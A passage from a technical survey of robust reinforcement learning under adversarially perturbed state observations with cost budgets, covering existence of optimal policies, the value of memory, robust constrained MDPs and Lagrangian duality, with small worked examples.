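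The coin is not statewise optimal either, because always staying earns 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$. To match that, a statewise optimal policy would have to stay with certainty in $S_2$ and $S_3$ after every report the adversary might send there, including "$S_1$". But a memoryless policy that stays after every report earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from every state.

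Moving with probability 0.1 is better than tossing a fair coin from every starting state, because the agent less often leaves the two states where staying is rewarded. Starting from $S_1$, a memoryless policy can guarantee at most about 60.7. An adversary that always sends the same report makes a memoryless agent use the same probabilities at every step, so only constant policies need checking, and the best of them moves with probability near 0.1.

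### Why memory does not restore statewise optimality

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a richer class of policies, such as history-dependent ones, might contain an optimum. The three-state example gave some support for this. An agent that can count its own moves earns 100 from $S_1$ by moving once and then staying forever, and it earns 100 from $S_2$ or $S_3$ by never moving. Each starting state therefore has an optimal plan, and the agent only needs to know which one to use.

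Kaplowitz and colleagues proved in 2026 that a statewise optimal policy may not exist even if policies can depend on history. Their proof by contradiction uses the same three states. Suppose that a history-dependent policy is statewise optimal. It must guarantee 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, because always staying does, and at least 50 from $S_1$, because flipping the coin does.

Now let the run start in $S_1$ with an honest adversary, so that every report is "$S_1$". The agent would earn nothing by staying forever, so it must move with positive probability at some step. Let $n$ be the first such step.

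Now suppose the run starts in $S_3$ and the adversary always reports "$S_1$". The agent receives the same reports and remembers the same actions as before, so it stays in $S_3$ with certainty until step $n$ and then moves with positive probability. Moving from $S_3$ earns nothing, so the total falls below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument works because the adversary can make a run from one state look exactly like an unperturbed run from another, so the agent can't tell the two apart however much of its history it remembers.

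The proof shows that every policy earns less than 100 from some state, but not how much less. We can get a bound by running three copies of the agent, one from each state, with the same random draws and "$S_1$" reported to all of them at every step. The copies take the same actions, and each move shifts all three along the cycle, so they always occupy different states. When they all stay, two of them earn 1. When they all move, only the copy in $S_1$ does. Their three totals therefore add up to at most $2/(1-\gamma) = 200$. The same limit applies to the sum of the three worst-case rewards of any policy, whereas statewise optimality would require a sum of 300.

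A policy can therefore guarantee at most 66.7 from every starting state. An agent with memory can guarantee about 66.3 from each state by choosing at random, once at the beginning, whether to move zero, one or two times, and then staying forever after those moves.

### A fixed starting distribution

The conflict between starting states disappears once the designer specifies how likely each one is. If the three are equally likely, always staying is optimal, because it earns 66.7 on average and no policy within the limit of 200 earns more. If the run is certain to start in $S_1$, the agent should move once and then stay.

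Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that if there is no budget and the model has finitely many states and actions, an optimal history-dependent policy always exists for a given starting distribution. Their proof treats the problem as a game between agent and adversary. If the game lasts a fixed number of steps, each side has finitely many complete plans, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the game has a Nash equilibrium, in which each side chooses its plan at random and neither could do better by changing its own probabilities. Kuhn's theorem converts the random choice between whole plans into random choices at each step, as long as each side remembers everything it has seen and done. The proof then lets the number of steps grow. Because of discounting, distant steps matter less and less, and a subsequence of the equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the endless game. The agent's policies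 in such equilibria are exactly its optimal robust policies.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding result for memoryless policies in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* They study teams in which an adversary perturbs each agent's view of the state. With one agent, the problem is an SA-MDP. They too find that there may be no policy that is best from every state and no equilibrium that holds from every state. They propose instead maximising the worst-case reward averaged over the distribution of starting states, and prove that some policy attains this maximum in finite models.

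Neither paper includes a budget. Adding a budget requires fixing the starting distribution, because the best policy for a CMDP can depend on that distribution even when the agent always observes the true state.

### Existence under a budget

The existence results extend to the SA-CMDP. The derivation below assumes finitely many states and actions, and starts with history-dependent policies.

Such a policy assigns an action distribution to each finite history of reports and actions. There are finitely many histories of each length, so all of them can be put in a single list. Any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence whose action probabilities converge at the first history on the list, which has a further subsequence whose probabilities also converge at the second, and so on. Taking the first policy from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a subsequence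 of the original that converges at every history. Its limit is also a policy, so the set of policies is compact.

It remains to show that the worst-case reward changes continuously with the policy. Consider only the first $N$ steps. The adversary has finitely many deterministic plans for them, and one of these is always a worst one, because it faces an ordinary decision problem once the policy is fixed. Under each plan, the expected reward is a polynomial in finitely many of the policy's probabilities, and the smallest of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. If $R$ is the largest absolute reward of one step, ignoring the later steps changes the result by at most

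$$\big|\,W_r^{\pi}(\mu) - W_{r,N}^{\pi}(\mu)\,\big| \le \frac{\gamma^N R}{1-\gamma},$$

where $W_{r,N}^{\pi}$ counts only the first $N$ steps. The limit is the same for every policy and shrinks to zero, so $W_r^{\pi}(\mu)$ is continuous as well. The worst-case cost is continuous for the same reason, with a maximum in place of the minimum.

The policies that satisfy $W_c^{\pi}(\mu) \le \kappa$ therefore form a closed subset of a compact set. If this subset is nonempty, the worst-case reward attains a maximum on it, and any policy that attains this maximum is optimal.

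The proof is shorter for memoryless policies. Such a policy is a finite list of action distributions, one for each reported state. The set of deterministic memoryless adversaries is also finite and includes a worst-case adversary. Under each adversary, reward and cost are continuous in the policy's probabilities. An optimal memoryless policy therefore exists whenever a feasible one does.

The proof also covers the objective that measures reward under true reports, because that reward is continuous too. It does not cover the objective that measures reward under the cost-maximising adversary, because a tiny change in the policy can change which false report maximises the cost, and the reward may then jump.

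The derivation does not cover robots and vehicles with continuous states. For these systems, the designer may be able to approach the best value but not reach it. This matters little in practice because training is approximate.

### Whether any policy is feasible

A designer can often establish feasibility without considering the adversary. A constant policy, which uses the same action probabilities after every report, behaves identically under every adversary, so its worst-case cost equals its cost without an adversary. If some constant policy is within budget, the SA-CMDP has a feasible policy and therefore an optimal one. At the junction, always waiting has zero cost, so it is feasible for every budget.

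Other tasks have no safe default. Suppose that waiting at a clear junction also has a cost of 1, because the car behind runs into the vehicle. Under true reports the vehicle can avoid all costs. But if every report is "blocked", the vehicle cannot distinguish clear junctions from blocked ones. Each is equally likely, so both actions have an expected cost of 1/2. The expected total is 5 under every policy, so a lower budget cannot be met. This adversary is possible even in the false-alarm version, since "blocked" is a permitted report in both states.

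If some report $o$ is permitted in every state, the search for an optimal policy can be restricted to policies that ignore reports. For any feasible policy, there is a second policy that acts as the first would if every report were $o$. The second policy has the same reward and cost as the first has against the adversary that always sends $o$, so its cost is within budget and its reward is at least the first policy's worst-case reward. No adversary can change either value, because the second policy ignores reports. If the first policy is memoryless, the second is constant. Otherwise, the second may still depend on the time step and on the agent's own past actions, as in the plan of moving once and then staying.

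If the perturbation sets are so large that they all contain the same report, an agent optimizing for the worst case gains nothing by using its sensors. Ignoring them is not always the only optimal choice, though. In the false-alarm version, trusting the report "clear" is just as good in the worst case.

### The junction when both lies are possible

At the junction, no policy within the budget of 1 can guarantee a reward above 2, even if the only possible lies are false alarms. A policy that goes with probability 0.2 regardless of the report achieves exactly 2, so it is optimal when both kinds of lie are possible.

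This is the only optimal memoryless policy. The budget caps the probability of going at 0.2 after either report. The worst-case reward is ten times the smaller of the two probabilities, so a reward of 2 requires both to be 0.2.

When reports are true and there is one budget, the theorem by Feinberg and Shwartz limits randomising to one state. Here the vehicle has to randomise after both reports, so the theorem does not hold for false reports.

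A deterministic memoryless policy does much worse. If the vehicle goes after at least one of the two reports, the adversary can send that report at every blocked junction and cause a cost of 5. The only deterministic memoryless policy within budget is to wait forever, which earns 0.

A policy that counts steps does almost as well as one that randomises. A vehicle that goes at steps 0, 1 and 22 and waits at all other times earns about 1.998 at a cost of about 0.999, and it also ignores the reports. An operator who cannot justify random driving decisions can therefore use a fixed schedule instead, although the schedule also seems hard to justify to a passenger.

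### Why the worst-case budget binds

The optimal policy at the two-lie junction uses its whole budget in the worst case. More generally, among history-dependent policies, if $\pi^*$ is optimal and some policy $\pi'$ that exceeds the budget has a higher worst-case reward, then $W_c^{\pi^*}(\mu) = \kappa$.

The proof adapts the mixing argument that Liu and colleagues used for true reports. Suppose that $\pi^*$ had a worst-case cost below $\kappa$. At the start of the run, let the agent follow $\pi'$ throughout with a small probability $\eta$, and $\pi^*$ otherwise. Whatever the adversary does, even if it learns the result of the draw, the expected reward is at least

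$$(1-\eta)\,W_r^{\pi^*}(\mu) + \eta\,W_r^{\pi'}(\mu),$$

which is more than $W_r^{\pi^*}(\mu)$. The expected cost is at most $(1-\eta)\,W_c^{\pi^*}(\mu) + \eta\,W_c^{\pi'}(\mu)$, which stays within $\kappa$ if $\eta$ is small enough. The mixture would then be feasible and better than $\pi^*$, which is impossible. A history-dependent agent does not need a separate record of the draw, because by Kuhn's theorem it can reproduce the mixture from its memory of past reports and actions.

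The condition compares worst-case rewards, so a policy that breaks the budget and earns more only when the state is reported truthfully does not satisfy it. A problem can therefore be tempting in the sense of Liu and colleagues and still leave part of the worst-case budget unused.

Memoryless agents cannot mix whole policies, so the result can fail for them. In one example, an agent meets two forks in a row, and the adversary can report any state as any other. Turning left twice gives a reward of 1, turning right twice gives a reward of 2 but has a cost of 1, and turning once each way gives no reward. The cost budget is 1/4, and there is no discounting.

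A memoryless vehicle turns right with the same probability $b$ at both forks, so it earns $(1-b)^2 + 2b^2$ at a cost of $b^2$. The budget allows $b$ up to 1/2, but the vehicle earns less than 1 for any $b$ between 0 and 2/3 because it sometimes turns once each way, which earns nothing. The best memoryless policy is therefore to turn left twice, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. A vehicle that remembers its first turn can choose right with probability 1/4 and then repeat its choice, which earns 1.25 and uses the whole budget.

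An optimal robust policy usually has no spare budget under the worst perturbation it is designed for, just as an optimal ordinary policy usually has none when observations are accurate. The robust policy stays within budget for every false observation in the perturbation sets, but a slightly larger set or a slightly wrong cost estimate can put it over. A designer who wants a safety margin has to set a lower budget.

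### What memory is worth

Memory helped at the forks even though the reports carried no information, because it let the agent coordinate its actions. Memory can also help an agent notice false reports, but an adversary can exploit memory too, so the net effect is less obvious.

Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-step game to measure it, described here in simplified notation. The agent first goes left, which leads to state $y$ or $z$ with equal probability, or right, which leads to $x$ or $y$. The adversary then reports the state truthfully or misreports $x$ as $y$, $y$ as $z$, or $z$ as $x$. Finally, the agent can make a bet that pays 2 in state $y$ and −2 in the other two. The alternatives pay at most 0.

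In the paper, the game's value to the agent is 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both have memory. An adversary with memory can report "$z$" in both possible states after the agent has gone left, and "$y$" in both after it has gone right. The reports then carry no information, and the bet is worth 0 on average. A memoryless adversary cannot do this because it has to treat state $y$ the same way after both choices.

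Memory does not make the agent worse off. The agent earns 0.25 when a memoryless adversary commits to its reporting rule first and the agent then chooses its best reply. In the SA-CMDP as specified here, the agent chooses its policy first, and the adversary knows that policy when it responds. An adversary with memory can then do no more harm to a memoryless agent than one without, so a memoryless policy cannot guarantee more than 0 against a memoryless adversary either. Always betting guarantees 0, so the guaranteed value is 0 with and without memory.

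The same reasoning applies to any model in which the adversary knows the agent's policy. Every memoryless policy is also a history-dependent one, and its worst case is the same whether or not the adversary has memory. Giving both the agent and the adversary memory can therefore raise the agent's best guaranteed reward but never lower it.

The paper's second test used a short version of Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The task lasted 12 decisions, each held for 30 frames. With the usual fixed start, the best plan did not depend on the screen, so false images could not affect it. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore randomized the start, choosing with equal probability between two positions whose screens were similar enough for the adversary to make the agent confuse them.

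| Freeway, 12 decisions | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.857 |
| both sides with memory | 0.817 |
| both sides memoryless | 0.759 |

An agent with memory recovered a little over half of what the memoryless agent lost to the adversary. The value with memory comes from an algorithm that converts the problem into a partially observable game, and it is accurate to about 0.0003. The memoryless value is an approximation, so the exact size of the gain is less certain. Both tests were small games without a cost budget, so we can't infer from them how much memory would help a real vehicle.

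### When false reports leave the best action unchanged

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, they argue that the states responsible for the non-existence results are rare, and that without them there is always a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal in every state. The same policy is optimal under true reports, so robustness would not require sacrificing ordinary performance.

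Their argument replaces the perturbation set with a smaller one. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected reward the agent can earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$ under true reports, and let $A^*(s)$ be the set of actions for which it is largest. The "intrinsic" neighbourhood of $s$ is

$$B^*(s) = \{\, \tilde{s} \in B(s) : A^*(\tilde{s}) = A^*(s) \,\}.$$

The set $B^*(s)$ contains only the permitted reports that have the same best actions as the true state. If the adversary must choose from this set, an optimal robust policy exists. The policy that is optimal under true reports responds to any such report with an action that is also best in the true state, so the adversary cannot reduce the policy's reward, and no other policy can earn more. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), reached the same conclusion by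 assuming that the permitted reports have the same best actions as the true state.

The theorem is correct, but its restriction rules out exactly the misreports that make the general problem hard. In the three-state example, moving is best in $S_1$ and staying is best in $S_2$ and $S_3$. Under the restriction, the adversary can still confuse $S_2$ with $S_3$, but it cannot misreport $S_1$ or report either of the others as $S_1$. The value from every starting state is then 100, and the adversary cannot reduce it.

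The main dispute is over how much the restriction excludes in realistic tasks. Li and colleagues prove that the two neighbourhoods differ only near states where several actions are equally good or where $Q^*$ is discontinuous. They estimate that for a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the affected states have a volume of about $\epsilon^d$, which is negligible when $d$ is large.

This estimate is too low in general. If $Q^*$ is continuous and different actions are best in different regions, the best actions tie on the boundary between those regions. This boundary is usually a surface, and the volume of states within $\epsilon$ of it is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. For example, if a straight line down the middle divides a unit square and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the states within $\epsilon$ of the line fill 2% of the square, whereas $\epsilon^2$ is 0.01%.

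States where a small perturbation changes the best action can be more common in higher dimensions. Suppose a state has 100 coordinates, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best action depends on whether their sum exceeds 50. An adversary that can shift every coordinate by 0.05 can shift the sum by 5, which is enough to change the best action in about 92% of states. This example is extreme, since few tasks depend equally on every coordinate, but it shows that a small perturbation radius alone does not make such states rare.

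There is a better argument for the optimistic view. Near a tie, choosing the wrong action may cost very little. Suppose that $Q^*(s,a)$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states. The agent's action is best for a state within $\epsilon$ of the true one, so in the true state it falls short of the best action by at most $2K\epsilon$. Added up over the run, the policy that is optimal under true reports loses at most

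$$\frac{2K\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

to any adversary, from every starting state. If rewards vary smoothly and perturbations are small, that policy is nearly statewise optimal without any restriction on the adversary. The bound is of no use where a small change of position separates a clean pass from a crash, because $K$ is then very large.

Li and colleagues also report supporting experiments on four Atari games, in which agents trained with their method earned nearly the same reward with and without an attack that searched for harmful changes to the image. The attack may have missed more harmful changes, but the result fits the idea that small changes to a game screen seldom change which action is best.

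They argue that ordinary training produces fragile agents, even though the optimal policy is robust, because it only approximates $Q^*$ and usually keeps the average error small. They construct a problem in which an estimate of $Q^*$ has an arbitrarily small average error, yet the adversary can make a harmful report at almost every state. Their training method aims to keep the largest error small, which prevents this.

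None of this carries over to a problem with a budget, because $Q^*$ counts only reward. At the two-lie junction, going always earns 1 and waiting earns nothing, so going maximizes $Q^*$ in both states. Both of the lies that can put the vehicle over budget therefore satisfy the intrinsic condition, and the theorem's statewise optimal policy is to go at every junction, at a cost of 5.

The definition could instead use the best policy within the budget. Under true reports, that policy goes with probability 1 at clear junctions and 0.2 at blocked ones. Because it behaves differently in the two states, the revised condition would forbid both lies, and the vehicle would receive only true reports.

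## Using robust constrained models and Lagrange multipliers

A finite SA-CMDP has an optimal policy whenever some policy is within budget, but the proof gives no practical way to find one. Robust CMDPs also combine a budget with an adversary and have a larger literature to draw methods from, but they model false reports poorly. Much of that literature tries to replace the budget with a penalty, using Lagrange multipliers. Multipliers are more useful for SA-CMDPs than the robust model is, provided that the agent can remember at least the result of one random draw.

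### Uncertain transitions

In a robust CMDP the agent always sees the true state, but the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. If $V_{r,P}^{\pi}$ and $V_{c,P}^{\pi}$ are the reward and cost under transition model $P$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V_{r,P}^{\pi}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V_{c,P}^{\pi}(\mu) \le \kappa .$$

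The model that is worst for the reward is not necessarily worst for the cost, just as the SA-CMDP has a separate adversary for each. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical application, in which a simulated car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, although gravity may be up to 20% stronger than in training.

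If $\mathcal{P}$ has no particular structure, even finding the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*. Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. In an $s$-rectangular set, it can choose them separately for every state, but must choose them jointly for all the actions in that state.

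If a road's grip is unknown but the same everywhere, the corresponding uncertainty set is not rectangular. A rectangular set would let the grip vary from bend to bend, taking the most harmful value at each. This is pessimistic, but it allows value iteration. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, relates $(s,a)$-rectangular models to games in which the players take turns, and $s$-rectangular models to games in which they move at the same time.

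### Why false reports do not fit

For a fixed memoryless policy, false reports do amount to uncertain transitions. A report of $\tilde{s}$ in state $s$ leads to the expected cost $\hat{c}(s,\tilde{s})$ and the next-state probabilities $\hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,\tilde{s})$, both averaged over the agent's draw of an action. The adversary's options in state $s$ are therefore

$$\mathcal{U}_s^{\pi} = \big\{\, \big(\hat{c}(s,\tilde{s}),\; \hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,\tilde{s})\big) : \tilde{s} \in B(s) \,\big\}.$$

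The adversary picks one option in each state before the agent draws its action, as with an $s$-rectangular set. Software that evaluates policies on such sets can compute the worst-case cost correctly if it lets the cost vary along with the transitions.

The difficulty is the superscript $\pi$, which means that the set changes with the policy. A constant policy reduces the set to a single option in each state, because every report produces the same behaviour. In a robust CMDP, by contrast, $\mathcal{P}$ stays the same whatever the agent does. A vehicle that goes with probability 0.2 after every report has a cost of 1 under any false reports. But if the probability of a blocked junction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 after the first step, the same vehicle's cost could reach $0.2 \times (0.5 + 9 \times 0.7) = 1.36$, even though it ignores the reports.

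An algorithm also cannot compute the set once and then hold it fixed. In the two-lie junction, suppose it computes the set for a vehicle that goes when it observes "clear" and waits when it observes "blocked". The adversary can make this vehicle do either thing at any junction. A fixed set gives the adversary this power whatever policy the vehicle adopts, so every policy appears to have a worst-case cost of 5. The algorithm would conclude that no policy can meet a budget of 1, although waiting forever has a cost of 0.

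A correct algorithm has to attribute the cost of a wrong action to the report that led to it. In this example, it should lower the probability of going when the report is "clear", even though all the cost arises at blocked junctions. An algorithm for robust CMDPs would instead adjust what the vehicle does when the report is "blocked", even though it already waits then.

### When a robust CMDP is a safe substitute

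A robust CMDP gives a safe answer if its fixed set contains every combination of cost and transitions that a false report could produce, for every policy under consideration. Its worst-case cost is then at least as high as the true worst-case cost under false reports, and its worst-case reward is at least as low. A policy that meets the budget in the robust CMDP therefore also meets it under false reports, but the reverse may not hold.

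The simplest set of this kind lets the adversary choose the agent's actions outright. It is always large enough, and it is useless for the same reason: the agent's policy has no effect. A smaller set works if the designer considers only policies that satisfy

$$\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \ge (1-\omega)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

for every action, every state and every permitted report. The behaviour after a false report is then a mixture: with probability $1-\omega$ the agent acts as it would have in the true state, and with probability $\omega$ it does something else. A robust CMDP in which the adversary overrides each action with probability $\omega$ covers all such attacks, as long as it charges the cost of the action actually taken. (A limit on the total variation distance would not be enough, since a distance of 0.05 allows an action with probability 0.05 to disappear altogether.)

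The robust CMDP restricts policies considerably even for small $\omega$. With $\omega = 0.1$, a vehicle that goes with probability $q$ at blocked junctions has a worst-case cost of $0.5 + 4.5q$ in the robust CMDP. A budget of 1 then limits $q$ to about 0.11, whereas a constant policy could safely use 0.2. A deterministic policy satisfies the condition with $\omega < 1$ only if, in each state, it takes the same action after every permitted report as after a true one.

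### Lagrange multipliers when reports are true

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price on cost. In place of a budget, the agent pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above $\kappa$ and receives $\lambda$ for each unit below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi}(\mu) - \lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(\mu) - \kappa\big).$$

For a fixed price, maximising $L$ is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$, so standard methods can solve it. The result is never below the best reward within the budget, because a policy that meets the budget never pays a penalty. This is called weak duality. The lowest such maximum over all prices is the dual value,

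$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; L(\pi,\lambda),$$

and strong duality holds if it equals the best reward within the budget. In an ordinary CMDP it does, provided that some policy is strictly within the budget.

At the junction with true reports, $L = 5p + 5q - \lambda(5q - 1)$. The vehicle should always go when the junction is clear. When it is blocked, the vehicle should go if $\lambda < 1$ and wait if $\lambda > 1$. The maximum of $L$ is $10 - 4\lambda$ for $\lambda \le 1$ and $5 + \lambda$ for $\lambda > 1$, so the dual value is 6, at $\lambda = 1$. This matches the best reward within the budget. However, at $\lambda = 1$ every value of $q$ maximizes $L$, including $q = 1$, which is far over budget, so in practice the right multiplier is not enough to identify $q = 0.2$.

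### The duality gap in robust CMDPs

With one transition model, reward and cost are both linear in the share of time the agent spends on each state and action. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains why this argument fails in a robust CMDP. If the worst model for the reward differs from the worst model for the cost, the penalised objective adds totals from two different transition models, and no single MDP has that sum as its total reward. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already warned that strong duality might fail, though its algorithm still relies on multipliers.

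The counterexample came from Ma and colleagues in 2025. In slightly different words, an agent earns 1 for every step it spends at home, and must also make at least $\rho$ discounted visits to an outpost. When it sets out, it fails to leave with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. From the outpost it always returns home at the next step, and $\gamma = 0.5$. (A minimum number of visits is a budget with the sign reversed.) The worst case for the reward is a failure probability of 0.25, which keeps the agent away from home the most, and the worst case for the visits is 0.75. If the agent sets out with probability $x$ whenever it is at home, it can guarantee

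$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875x}, \qquad \text{visits} = \frac{0.125x}{0.5 + 0.0625x}.$$

The paper reports a duality gap of 21/22 at $\rho = 1$. This cannot be right because no policy satisfies the constraint. Even an agent that always sets out can guarantee only 2/9 of a visit. The gap also has the wrong sign, since weak duality rules out a dual value below the primal value.

The example works with a smaller requirement, however. At $\rho = 0.1$, the best memoryless policy sets out with probability 0.42 and guarantees a reward of about 1.727, while the dual value is about 1.755. This small gap shows that strong duality can fail.

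An agent can close this gap by remembering one coin toss. At the start, it chooses with probability 0.45 to set out at every opportunity, and otherwise to stay at home forever. This guarantees exactly 0.1 visits and a reward of 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy would match how often, on average, this mixture takes each action in each state. When transitions are uncertain, the memoryless policy that matches the mixture under one model does not match it under another.

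*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) obtains strong duality in this way. According to Ma and colleagues, its agent draws a deterministic policy at the start and keeps to it. They object that this changes the class of policies and so redefines the problem. The objection matters little to a designer, because almost any agent can store the result of one draw.

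### Searching for the best policy

Even where strong duality holds, solving the problem still requires maximising the penalised objective. Dynamic programming fails in a robust CMDP because the best action in a state depends on more than what happens after that state, and linear programming fails because the robust problem is not linear or convex in the usual variables. This leaves policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by many small changes.

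Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2024 that these methods can get stuck. Their example has two possible transition models. The first is worst for the objective and the second is worst for the constraint. A small change of policy improves the objective under the first model and worsens the constraint under the second by the same amount, so the effects cancel and the search stops, even though a large change would improve the total. For any discount factor $\gamma$, the policy where the search stops can be worse than the best one by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, which is about 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$, with a cost of at most 1 per step.

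Their remedy is the epigraph form, which sets a target for the reward and asks whether any policy can meet both the target and the budget. With $W_r^{\pi}$ and $W_c^{\pi}$ as the worst-case reward and cost, the question for a target $y$ is whether

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max\big\{\, y - W_r^{\pi}(\mu),\;\; W_c^{\pi}(\mu) - \kappa \,\big\} \;\le\; 0 .$$

A bisection search then finds the highest achievable target. At the junction with true reports, the minimum is 0 for $y = 6$, at $p = 1$ and $q = 0.2$. For $y = 7$ it is 0.5, so no policy within the budget earns 7. Each small policy update now addresses only the larger of the two shortfalls, so opposing gradients never cancel.

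The reformulation is correct, but the paper's claim that policy gradients always solve the inner minimisation was wrong, and an erratum on its first page now withdraws the main result. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, which has the same first author, gives a counterexample with three states, two actions and two transition models. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for always taking the second action and 0.1 for always taking the first. Any slight move away from always taking the second action raises the worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it more under the other, so a gradient search that starts there and takes small steps does not leave.

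The same paper proves that deciding whether some memoryless policy meets the constraints of a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even with $(s,a)$-rectangular transitions. The proof encodes a logic puzzle using one cost constraint for each clause, so it does not show that the problem is hard with a single budget.

The epigraph method's test results are still valid as observations. In randomly generated problems with five constraints, the method found policies that met the constraints and had low objective costs, while multiplier methods failed to find such policies in some settings.

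Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid the bisection search. If $J_0^{\pi}$ is the worst-case total of a cost that stands for the objective, they minimise

$$\max\big\{\, J_0^{\pi}/M,\;\; W_c^{\pi}(\mu) - \kappa \,\big\}$$

for a large constant $M$. When the policy is well over budget, the second term is larger and the method reduces the violation. Otherwise it improves the objective. With costs of at most 1 per step, the best policy for this expression exceeds the budget by at most $1/(M(1-\gamma))$. Their tests used $M = 50$ throughout, which allows an excess of up to 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 2 at $\gamma = 0.99$. On four test problems at $\gamma = 0.9$, their method took between 49 and 177 seconds, and the epigraph method took between 191 and 454.

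Under three demanding assumptions, their stronger theorem guarantees a policy with no constraint violation and a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

- The optimal policy must be under budget by a known margin. In an ordinary CMDP this excludes every tempting problem, such as the junction with true reports, because the optimal policy there uses its whole budget.
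- Every possible transition probability $P$ must satisfy $\gamma P \le \beta P_0$ for some $\beta < 1$, where $P_0$ is its value in the reference model. At $\gamma = 0.9$, no transition can then be more than about 11% likelier than in the reference model, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit is about 1%.
- One policy must minimise the combined expression from every starting state. This fails at the junction even with true reports, because the best probability of entering a blocked junction depends on whether the first junction is clear or blocked.

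A second theorem drops the margin assumption but keeps the other two. It allows a violation of up to $\varepsilon$ and needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Ganguly and colleagues present their result as an improvement on the epigraph method's guarantee, which no longer exists. The hardness proof also implies that, unless P = NP, an efficient method for problems with many constraints must make an assumption of this kind.

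Ma and colleagues' own algorithm, RRPO, improves a constraint when it is violated and the objective when it falls below the best value so far. It also keeps a record of the best acceptable policy. In a small grid world, it learned a longer, safer path where a non-robust method took the shortest one. Its guarantees for the objective and the constraints both include an error proportional to the largest total variation distance between two models in the uncertainty set. More training does not reduce this error. A false report that switches a deterministic policy to another action can produce a distance of 1, so the guarantees would be weak for false reports even if the algorithm could handle them.

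### Strong duality under false reports

The SA-CMDP with separate adversaries for reward and cost has a more favourable structure, as the following derivation shows. It starts from the same mixing argument that showed why the worst-case budget binds. If a history-dependent agent follows policy $\pi_1$ for the whole run with probability $w$, and $\pi_2$ otherwise, then

$$W_r^{\text{mix}} \ge w\,W_r^{\pi_1} + (1-w)\,W_r^{\pi_2}, \qquad W_c^{\text{mix}} \le w\,W_c^{\pi_1} + (1-w)\,W_c^{\pi_2},$$

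with every value taken at $\mu$. Over history-dependent policies, the problem therefore maximises a concave function under a convex constraint.

Let $R^*$ be the best worst-case reward within the budget. Consider all pairs $(u,v)$ for which some policy has a worst-case reward of at least $u$ and exceeds the budget by at most $v$ in the worst case. By the two inequalities, these pairs form a convex set. It contains no pair with $u > R^*$ and $v \le 0$, because the corresponding policy would be within budget and better than the best. A straight line therefore separates the set from that region: there are numbers $\alpha, \beta \ge 0$, not both zero, such that

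$$\alpha u - \beta v \le \alpha R^*$$

for every pair in the set. If $\alpha$ were zero, $v$ could never be negative, but a policy strictly within the budget gives a negative $v$. So $\alpha$ is positive, and dividing by it gives a price $\lambda = \beta/\alpha$ with

$$W_r^{\pi}(\mu) - \lambda\,\big(W_c^{\pi}(\mu) - \kappa\big) \le R^* \quad \text{for every policy } \pi .$$

The dual value is therefore at most $R^*$, and by weak duality it is at least $R^*$, so the two are equal. Strong duality holds whenever some history-dependent policy is strictly within budget. The same proof works if the objective is the reward under true reports.

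In the two-lie junction, the correct Lagrange multiplier is 2. If every report is "blocked", the vehicle's reward is twice its cost $C$, whatever its policy. The worst-case reward $W_r$ is therefore at most $2C$ and the worst-case cost $W_c$ is at least $C$, so $W_r - 2(W_c - 1)$ cannot exceed 2, which is the best reward that any policy within the budget can guarantee. One more unit of budget adds 2 units of guaranteed reward, compared with 1 under true reports.

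### What changes for memoryless agents

Strong duality can fail for memoryless policies, as in the example with two forks in a row. The proof does not cover these policies because a memoryless agent cannot mix whole policies. Ma and colleagues' counterexample concerns uncertain transitions, so it does not settle this case, and neither do the other papers on robust CMDPs.

In that example, a memoryless agent that turns right with probability $b$ at each fork earns $(1-b)^2 + 2b^2$ at a cost of $b^2$, and the budget is 1/4. Its penalised reward is

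$$(1-b)^2 + 2b^2 - \lambda\big(b^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\big).$$

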